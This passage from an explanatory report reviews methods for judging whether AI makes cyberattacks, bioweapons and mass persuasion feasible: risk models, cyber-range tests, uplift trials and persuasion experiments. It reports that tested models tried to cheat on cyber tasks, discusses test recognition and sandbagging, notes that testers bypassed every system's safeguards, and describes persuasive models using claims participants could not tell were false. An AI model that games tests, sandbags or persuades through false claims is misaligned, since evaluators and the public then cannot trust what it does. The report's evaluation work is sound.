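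P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

where sᵢ means that tactic i succeeds. Attackers often have several techniques for one tactic, and the team distinguished between attackers who can try them all and those who have to pick one. With two independent techniques that each work 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 64% chance, while one who must choose has only 40%.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the modeled expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the results across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimated damage was higher still under the assumption that AI could solve all the benchmark tasks.

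For the large infrastructure facilities, the estimators believed that AI at the time couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the tasks probably could. The higher estimates may now be more accurate, since OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra met its Critical cyber threshold.

However, the estimates behind these nine results came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had it play five invented cybersecurity experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. Nine human experts also estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. They expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when it could do everything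 the weaker one could.

AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, but these reductions are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. Such ranges can leave out the few extremely costly attacks that pull up an average, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

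How the team chose the scenarios matters even more for feasibility. They kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so "seven out of nine" is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also excluded attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs, on the grounds that amateurs generally can't carry them out. Whether AI could change that is one of the main questions for anyone assessing attacks on essential services, but the models can't be used to answer it because the team excluded those attacks before building them.

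Measuring harm only in dollars is another limitation. A blackout that killed hospital patients might do less economic damage than a large data theft, and would then look less serious.

### A network built around a threshold

Analysts can estimate how likely AI is to push a class of harm past an agreed limit, rather than assessing selected attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

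The analyst starts with a threshold and breaks it down into measurable variables. In the group's example, AI crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it changes the threat very quickly or dramatically. For phishing, the variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how much of the work they can automate and how effective the countermeasures are. The analyst draws arrows between the variables, fills in the probability tables from test results, attack records and expert opinion, and checks the network. New evidence about one variable then changes the probabilities of the others.

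Filling in the tables can be hard even with plenty of data. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, about four times as many. But the count doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI, and capable chatbots became widely available only partway through that period. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products.

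Researchers have used Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, including ship collisions and explosions that spread from one industrial unit to the next. An analyst can build such a network without records of a past catastrophe, but the fewer records there are, the more the result depends on judgement.

### A network with three nodes

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose two variables affect whether cyberattacks on essential services cross a threshold, such as leaving a million people without power for more than a day in a given year. There is a 60% chance that attackers have a capable AI model and, independently, a 50% chance that defences are strong.

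| Attackers' AI | Defences | Chance of this combination | Chance of crossing the threshold | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Weak | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Capable | Strong | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Not capable | Weak | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Not capable | Strong | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **0.085** |

The overall chance of crossing the threshold is 8.5%. If tests then confirm that attackers have a capable model, only the top two rows still apply, and the chance becomes

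0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

or 12.5%. The analyst has updated the estimate without describing a single attack.

The same table can help with decisions. If a government raised the chance of strong defences to 90%, the risk would fall to 6.5% even if attackers had a capable model, which is lower than the 8.5% the analyst started with. The analyst can also reason backwards from the harm. If the threshold has been crossed, the chance that defences were weak is 0.068 / 0.085, or 80%.

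But the assumption of independence may be wrong. Defenders can use capable AI too, so strong defences might be more common when such models exist. If the chance of strong defences is 70% with a capable model and 20% without one, which still averages 50%, the overall risk is 7.1% and rises to only 9.5% when tests confirm that a capable model exists. If capable AI instead tends to overwhelm defences, so that the chance of strong defences is 30% with a capable model and 80% without one, the overall risk is 9.9% and rises to 15.5%. The separate estimates for AI and defences are the same in all three versions, so an analyst with only those estimates could not tell which version is right.

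### Choosing between the methods

Murray and colleagues also represent each of their cyber scenarios as a Bayesian network, so the two methods differ mainly in what the network describes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, compares the approaches and draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. Its authors include people who developed each method, so it is not an independent review.

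| | Scenario method (Murray and colleagues) | Threshold network (Jackson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Selected types of attack | Variables that jointly decide whether a harm crosses a threshold |
| Inputs | Records of past attacks, benchmark scores, expert estimates | Similar evidence, plus data on defences and on how people use the AI |
| Steps | Select scenarios, estimate damage without AI, estimate the effect of AI, combine | Define the threshold, choose variables, draw links, assign probabilities, check and update |
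| Output | A range of annual damage for each scenario | The probability of crossing the threshold, and the variables that affect it most |
| Main weaknesses | Omits unselected scenarios and treats attackers and defenders as fixed | Can't show feedback loops without extensions, and the tables grow very quickly |

Attackers and defenders respond to each other, but the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so an analyst can't show a defence prompting a new attack that prompts a new defence. Adding detail also takes a lot of work, because a node with ten influences, each with two possible states, needs a table with 1,024 rows.

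The workshop participants generally expected analysts to need several models. A model that is useful for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor for choosing which defence to buy. Two models can also give different estimates of the total damage but rank the defences in the same order, and that ranking may be all an official with a limited budget needs. Such agreement would be weak evidence if both models relied on the same experts or left out the same routes to harm.

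Both methods are easier to apply to cyberattacks than to a loss of control over AI. Cybersecurity analysts have a shared catalogue of attackers' tactics, and Jackson and colleagues note that nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but an early step is to estimate the risk without AI, and it is not clear what that means when the AI system is itself the source of the danger.

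### Missing routes and unproven numbers

A model's result depends on the routes its authors included. Suppose the analyst with the three-node network considered only attacks through electricity companies' own computers, and overlooked attacks through a supplier. If the overlooked route has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the true risk is

1 − 0.915 × 0.95 ≈ 0.131

or about 13%. The omission matters more than the news that attackers have a capable model, and nothing in the original network would reveal it. Several workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only part of the possible harm. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, provided that its inputs are sound, but it can't show that a risk is low enough.

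Wrongly treating a model's inputs as independent can make the result too high or too low. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating every such relationship takes a lot of work, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Murray and colleagues partly address this by linking many steps to the same benchmark scores, so that a more capable AI can improve several steps together.

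The more basic problem with using these models to judge feasibility is that the answer is already among the inputs. The analyst who wrote 0.20 in the top row of the network had assumed that attackers with a capable AI could cross the threshold, and someone who thought this impossible would have written zero. The calculation can't confirm either assumption. Likewise, a fault tree in which nobody could complete any minimal cut set rules out only the routes it includes. Both diagrams are still useful, because critics can see exactly which number or branch they reject.

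Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model, since nobody can check the whole model against catastrophes that haven't happened. Analysts can vary an input to see whether the conclusion changes, and spend less effort on the inputs that make little difference. They can also compare a single estimate, such as how much AI helps a novice hacker, with the results of an experiment.

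## Tests of what AI systems can do

The most direct experiment is to give an AI system a task and see whether it succeeds. To conclude from a success that a class of harm is feasible, an assessor has to accept three premises:

- The system succeeded through an ability that it would also have outside the test.
- The task is a bottleneck, so whoever can do it gains something that attackers used to lack.
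- The test resembles real conditions closely enough for the success to carry over.

Suppose an AI model breaks into a simulated electricity company without human help. If the premises connecting this result to real attacks hold, a shortage of skilled hackers no longer prevents attacks on such companies, regardless of who the attackers are or what they do next. This conclusion doesn't require a detailed scenario, but any of the premises could be false.

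Models sometimes pass tests by cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded as well as whether it did. A pass that used a shortcut can still be useful evidence, since criminals ignore rules too. But if the shortcut relied on a fault in the test's own software, the pass is poor evidence that the model could attack any other network.

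The tested task may also not be what limits attackers. For example, a model that writes flawless deceptive emails adds little for a gang that already writes good ones.

Differences between test and real conditions can make a harm seem more or less feasible than it is. For example, an attack is easier if the test leaves out defenders, and harder if the test tightly limits how much text the model can process.

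### Simulated attacks on company networks

Cyberattacks suit this kind of test because they happen on computers, so testers can imitate the target. AISI started with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, this Anthropic model succeeded at them 73% of the time.

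Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such challenges are unrealistic and mostly leave out defenders' monitoring. He says the institute moved to simulated networks, called cyber ranges, partly because of the requirements of risk models.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six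 of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence. The later version finished it in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

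Cooling Tower is more relevant to attacks on essential services, because it focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In the fault tree for a blackout, both routes required knowledge of control systems. The three completions are some evidence that AI could supply that knowledge, but they don't show whether a power company's staff would manage to restore service by hand.

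Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company would be. AISI describes them as small networks to which the attacker has already gained access. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI notes that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was uncertain.

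The missing alarms are especially important for a model that often fails. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. On a defended network, the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack.

### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it.

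| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
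| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's total leaves out a run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many attackers could therefore afford a run, but the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so attackers would first need a version without them.

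A configuration error also gave the models extra access to internal systems, so they began from "a position of assumed compromise", according to AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They still had no login details, but the results don't show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

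Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, offers some evidence on what such a team might change. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of narrow tasks. Astra, the newer model, did better at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly any better at evading detection, where it averaged 52% compared with Sol's 51%. The set had only 22 tasks across all three areas, so this is a rough measure, but it suggests that the newer model improved least at evading detection, the skill a live security team would test most.

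Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

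That claim of feasibility includes its conditions, and the evidence supports it fairly well. A claim that AI could black out a region would need much more evidence, since the models were only tasked with gaining control of one part of a small office network.

### Question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge

Testers can build a harmless imitation of a company's network but not of a biological attack, so they test parts of the problem. A quick and common method, which AISI has used, is to ask a model hundreds of questions and have software score the answers. By December 2025, the most advanced systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department.

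These tests measure whether a model can give the right written answer to a clear question, and the score can overstate even that. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. The model's training data may also have included the questions, or very similar ones.

A cyber range test ends with the attacker in control of the simulated network, so an AI system that passes has carried out most of an attack on that network. A perfect score on a written biology test shows only written knowledge. It doesn't measure hands-on laboratory skill, the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong, or access to materials and equipment. It also doesn't show that the knowledge was scarce, since a determined person might find the same answers in a library.

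The tests also leave out the user. The specialists who write the questions have already worked out what to ask, and they can recognise a wrong answer. A novice may not be able to do either. Researchers can study this only by giving people real tasks and comparing those who have an AI system with those who don't.

For these reasons a low score was always more informative than a high one. A model that gets basic questions wrong would be a poor guide for a novice, so a low score gave some reassurance if the testers had tried hard to get good answers. Now that models outscore specialists, developers can no longer use these tests for reassurance, and a high score is still weak evidence that an attack is feasible.

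### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model takes over a network once under fair conditions, it has the ability to do so, even if it fails the next nine times. A model that never succeeds may still have the ability, because the testers may not have brought it out.

A model may fail a test through bad luck even if it can sometimes do the task. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Poor instructions or a lack of suitable software tools can also cause it to fail.

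Tests can also understate what a model can do by limiting how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. AISI estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. To compare models over time, it limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, models could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that more would have improved their results further.

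A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI cautioned that the result didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer version completed the range.

Models may recognise that they are in a test. When AISI placed an open-source AI agent in an isolated computing environment, the agent identified the institute by name despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though the experiment doesn't show that any model has hidden one this way.

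The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". More money, better tools or a human guiding the model could have produced a stronger attack. But the unintended access at the start made the task easier, so the findings are a floor for a network with that error, and the models might have done worse without it.

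### Arguments from inability

Developers still rely on models' failures in tests when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published a template in November 2024 for the part of a safety case that shows a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. In this kind of argument, the developer generally identifies a task that every known route to the harm requires, shows that the model can't do it even when testers try hard to get its best performance, and concludes that the model can't enable the harm.

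A bottleneck argument like this one fails if the developer has overlooked a route to the harm that doesn't require the task. It also needs a safety margin, because someone outside the company may later get better performance from the same model.

Even a sound argument that a harm is infeasible stops holding once models improve enough. Suppose every route to the harm requires a model to complete an eight-hour task reliably, and the best model can manage only one hour. Its time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, has to double three times before the argument fails. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons in its cyber tests doubled every eight months, which would have given the developer two years. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would give the developer about 14 months. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially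 exceeded both trends, although it couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

These figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them under timed conditions. But Zero Energy showed the same problem more directly. The institute expected this range, its hardest, to remain difficult for models, and two models solved it the first time they tried.

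A harm can also become feasible at different times for different attackers. Haigh says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the most advanced ones by four to six months, and he expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. According to Help Net Security, he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A developer who argues that a model is incapable of a harm should therefore state which version the argument covers, how large a budget the testers used, and when they will repeat the tests.

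Once a model has the ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will keep people from using that ability, and this requires different tests from those that measure the ability itself. DSIT reported in December 2025 that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. But they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

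### How thresholds turn results into judgements

A model passes some tests and fails others, and its developer has to judge what the results show overall. A threshold specifies in advance which capability would be serious enough to change how the developer handles the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had met its Critical cyber threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out novel attacks on such targets.

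Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on both kinds of ability. Of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. In a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, it succeeded at least once in nine of them. But Irregular concluded that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

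Someone who takes "well-protected" to mean fully hardened could therefore doubt that Irregular's results meet the threshold. Zero Energy is stronger evidence that the models can carry out novel attacks. The testers gave the models only an objective, and the models devised their own techniques for attacking a substantially protected network. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought the findings supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. These results came out three months after OpenAI's decision, so they serve only as a check on it.

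OpenAI treats a capability threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. This makes sense because a model's failure on a test proves little about what it can't do. A company that waited for a model to succeed completely would count every badly run test as evidence of safety. However, OpenAI's rule may lead to unnecessary restrictions on some models.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers significant help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. This result doesn't show that a novice could carry out an attack, because the model can't supply materials or practical skill.

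The CB-2 finding rests on what this model is unable to do, so it could be out of date by the next model. It is also harder to test, because specialists can check a model's answers about known weapons against what they already know, but they have no established answers for a novel weapon. Testers instead have to judge from related scientific tasks whether the model could help.

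## Trials that measure what people achieve with AI help

To measure uplift, a trial must compare similar groups of people with and without an AI system. If p₁ is the share who succeed with AI and p₀ is the share who succeed without it, uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀.

A very capable model may add little to what skilled people can already do. If 90% of trained biologists can finish a task using textbooks, colleagues and a search engine, no AI system can raise their success rate by more than ten percentage points. A mediocre model might raise novices' success rate from 2% to 10%, because they have nobody else to ask. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't, so the best trials randomly assign who gets access to it.

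The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. Most trials give it only the internet. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023. If each new model were compared with the previous year's, it might seem to add only a little, even if the small gains added up to a large one.

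### Planning studies from 2024

Two early studies of biological attacks looked only at plans and written answers. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three planned fictional attacks. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. The teams worked for up to 80 hours, and judges scored their plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

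OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned some people in each group to use only the internet and the rest to use GPT-4 as well. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too small to be conclusive. A forum post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

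Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive. RAND had recruited only 15 teams for four scenarios and three sets of tools, little more than one team per combination, so one unusually good team could change the result. The studies also couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a plan, the step at which many biologists expected novices to fail.

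### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The materials were harmless, and completing all five tasks would not have produced anything dangerous.

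The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions or a teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

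The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Slightly fewer did so with AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the core task with the highest success rate | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

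Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers made no correction for testing several outcomes, arguing that each task measured a separate skill. But other results also favoured AI. People who had it completed the task in the second row about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues chose to combine the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less trust than one planned before the results were known.

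### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The ratio of the two completion rates is

5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

and its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the combined estimate by coincidence.) Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this means that the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. AI might have made novices much less likely to succeed, perhaps by misleading them, which would reduce the danger. It might also have more than doubled their chances. "No significant difference" covers both possibilities.

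With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, or more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

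The trial still provides evidence about very large effects. If the models of mid-2025 had multiplied novices' success rate by ten, about 50 people in the AI group would have finished rather than four. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's organisers says the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also gave them a figure for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The 2024 studies could do neither because they measured what people wrote.

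The five people who succeeded without AI also matter for judging feasibility, because they show that a few novices can learn these skills from the internet in eight weeks. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

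### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Perhaps AI added little because laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Alternatively, the models may have given bad advice. A new model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can teach manual skills.

Results from computer-only tasks suggest that text was not the main obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also outperformed experts with only the internet on three of four sets of tasks. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that on one difficult virology test, recent models scored 55% to 61% alone, novices using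 AI scored 28%, and experts averaged 22%.

Novices may therefore fail to ask the right questions, or may reject correct answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do better, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), looked for bad advice in the trial's transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a choice of materials that participants could work out on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right request, and only 12 of them completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options and then used a wrong one, so the low completion rate may partly reflect that choice rather than poor practical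 skill. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

People who chose the right materials may also have been better at practical work, so correcting everyone else's choice might not have brought them up to 41%. The analysis still weakens the claim that practical skill was the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect later trials could show more uplift.

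### A trial with a 2026 model

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In the closest comparison, from Anthropic's system card, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a demanding virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but nobody in any group produced a complete procedure. Anthropic had said it would consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8.

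The internet group had only six people, so the size of the uplift is very uncertain. Small differences between the models are also hard to interpret. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, but they had four days rather than three to use their 16 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures when it worked as an agent without a biologist, so the experts seem to have added little to what it could do alone.

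An average of 4.3 critical failures is reassuring about these biologists, but less reassuring about a team that could find and correct the errors. Experts who separately examined Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply be worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Researchers can test persuasion directly by letting an AI system try to change someone's mind, whereas they can't let participants make a weapon. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI with human persuaders because a campaign without AI would have to hire people.

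In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' agreement compared with the control group.

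| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
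| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

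In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### From conversations to mass manipulation

A million conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the policy experiments, would take about 233,000 hours and cost a campaign about £33 million at the £140 an hour that the canvassers received. A model that was only as persuasive as a canvasser could still provide large uplift, because it can hold many conversations at once. The experiments therefore support quite well one part of the case for mass manipulation, which is that the supply of skilled persuaders need no longer limit a campaign, at least for typed conversations.

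Reaching people may be a bigger obstacle. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas most people ignore messages from strangers. If a campaign persuaded one person in twenty to have such a conversation, a shift of 13 points among them would raise average agreement across the population by only 0.65 points.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the example above, that would leave an average shift of about 0.1 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the shift, but these experiments did not test this.

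A shift of 0.1 points could matter in a very close vote, especially if the campaign reached the right people. But someone who agrees slightly more with a policy may not change their vote, and someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus may not give up their savings. People also hear from the other side, which may have the same models. A claim that mass manipulation is feasible needs evidence on reach, repetition and opposition, as well as on persuasion in a single conversation.

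### Skilled groups, rare successes and outdated models

Most biological trials recruit novices, partly because they are easier to find. A state laboratory or a well-funded group would have trained staff, better equipment and perhaps years to work. Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours over eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. The trial can't show whether a model that gives novices little help would save a skilled team months or add nothing because the team already knows the answers.

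Researchers can recruit experts, as Anthropic did, but for a novel weapon the graders would again have no established answer to check the work against. Asking people to develop such a weapon would also be unethical. In its account of the trial, METR acknowledges that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to run and recommends starting to develop them now.

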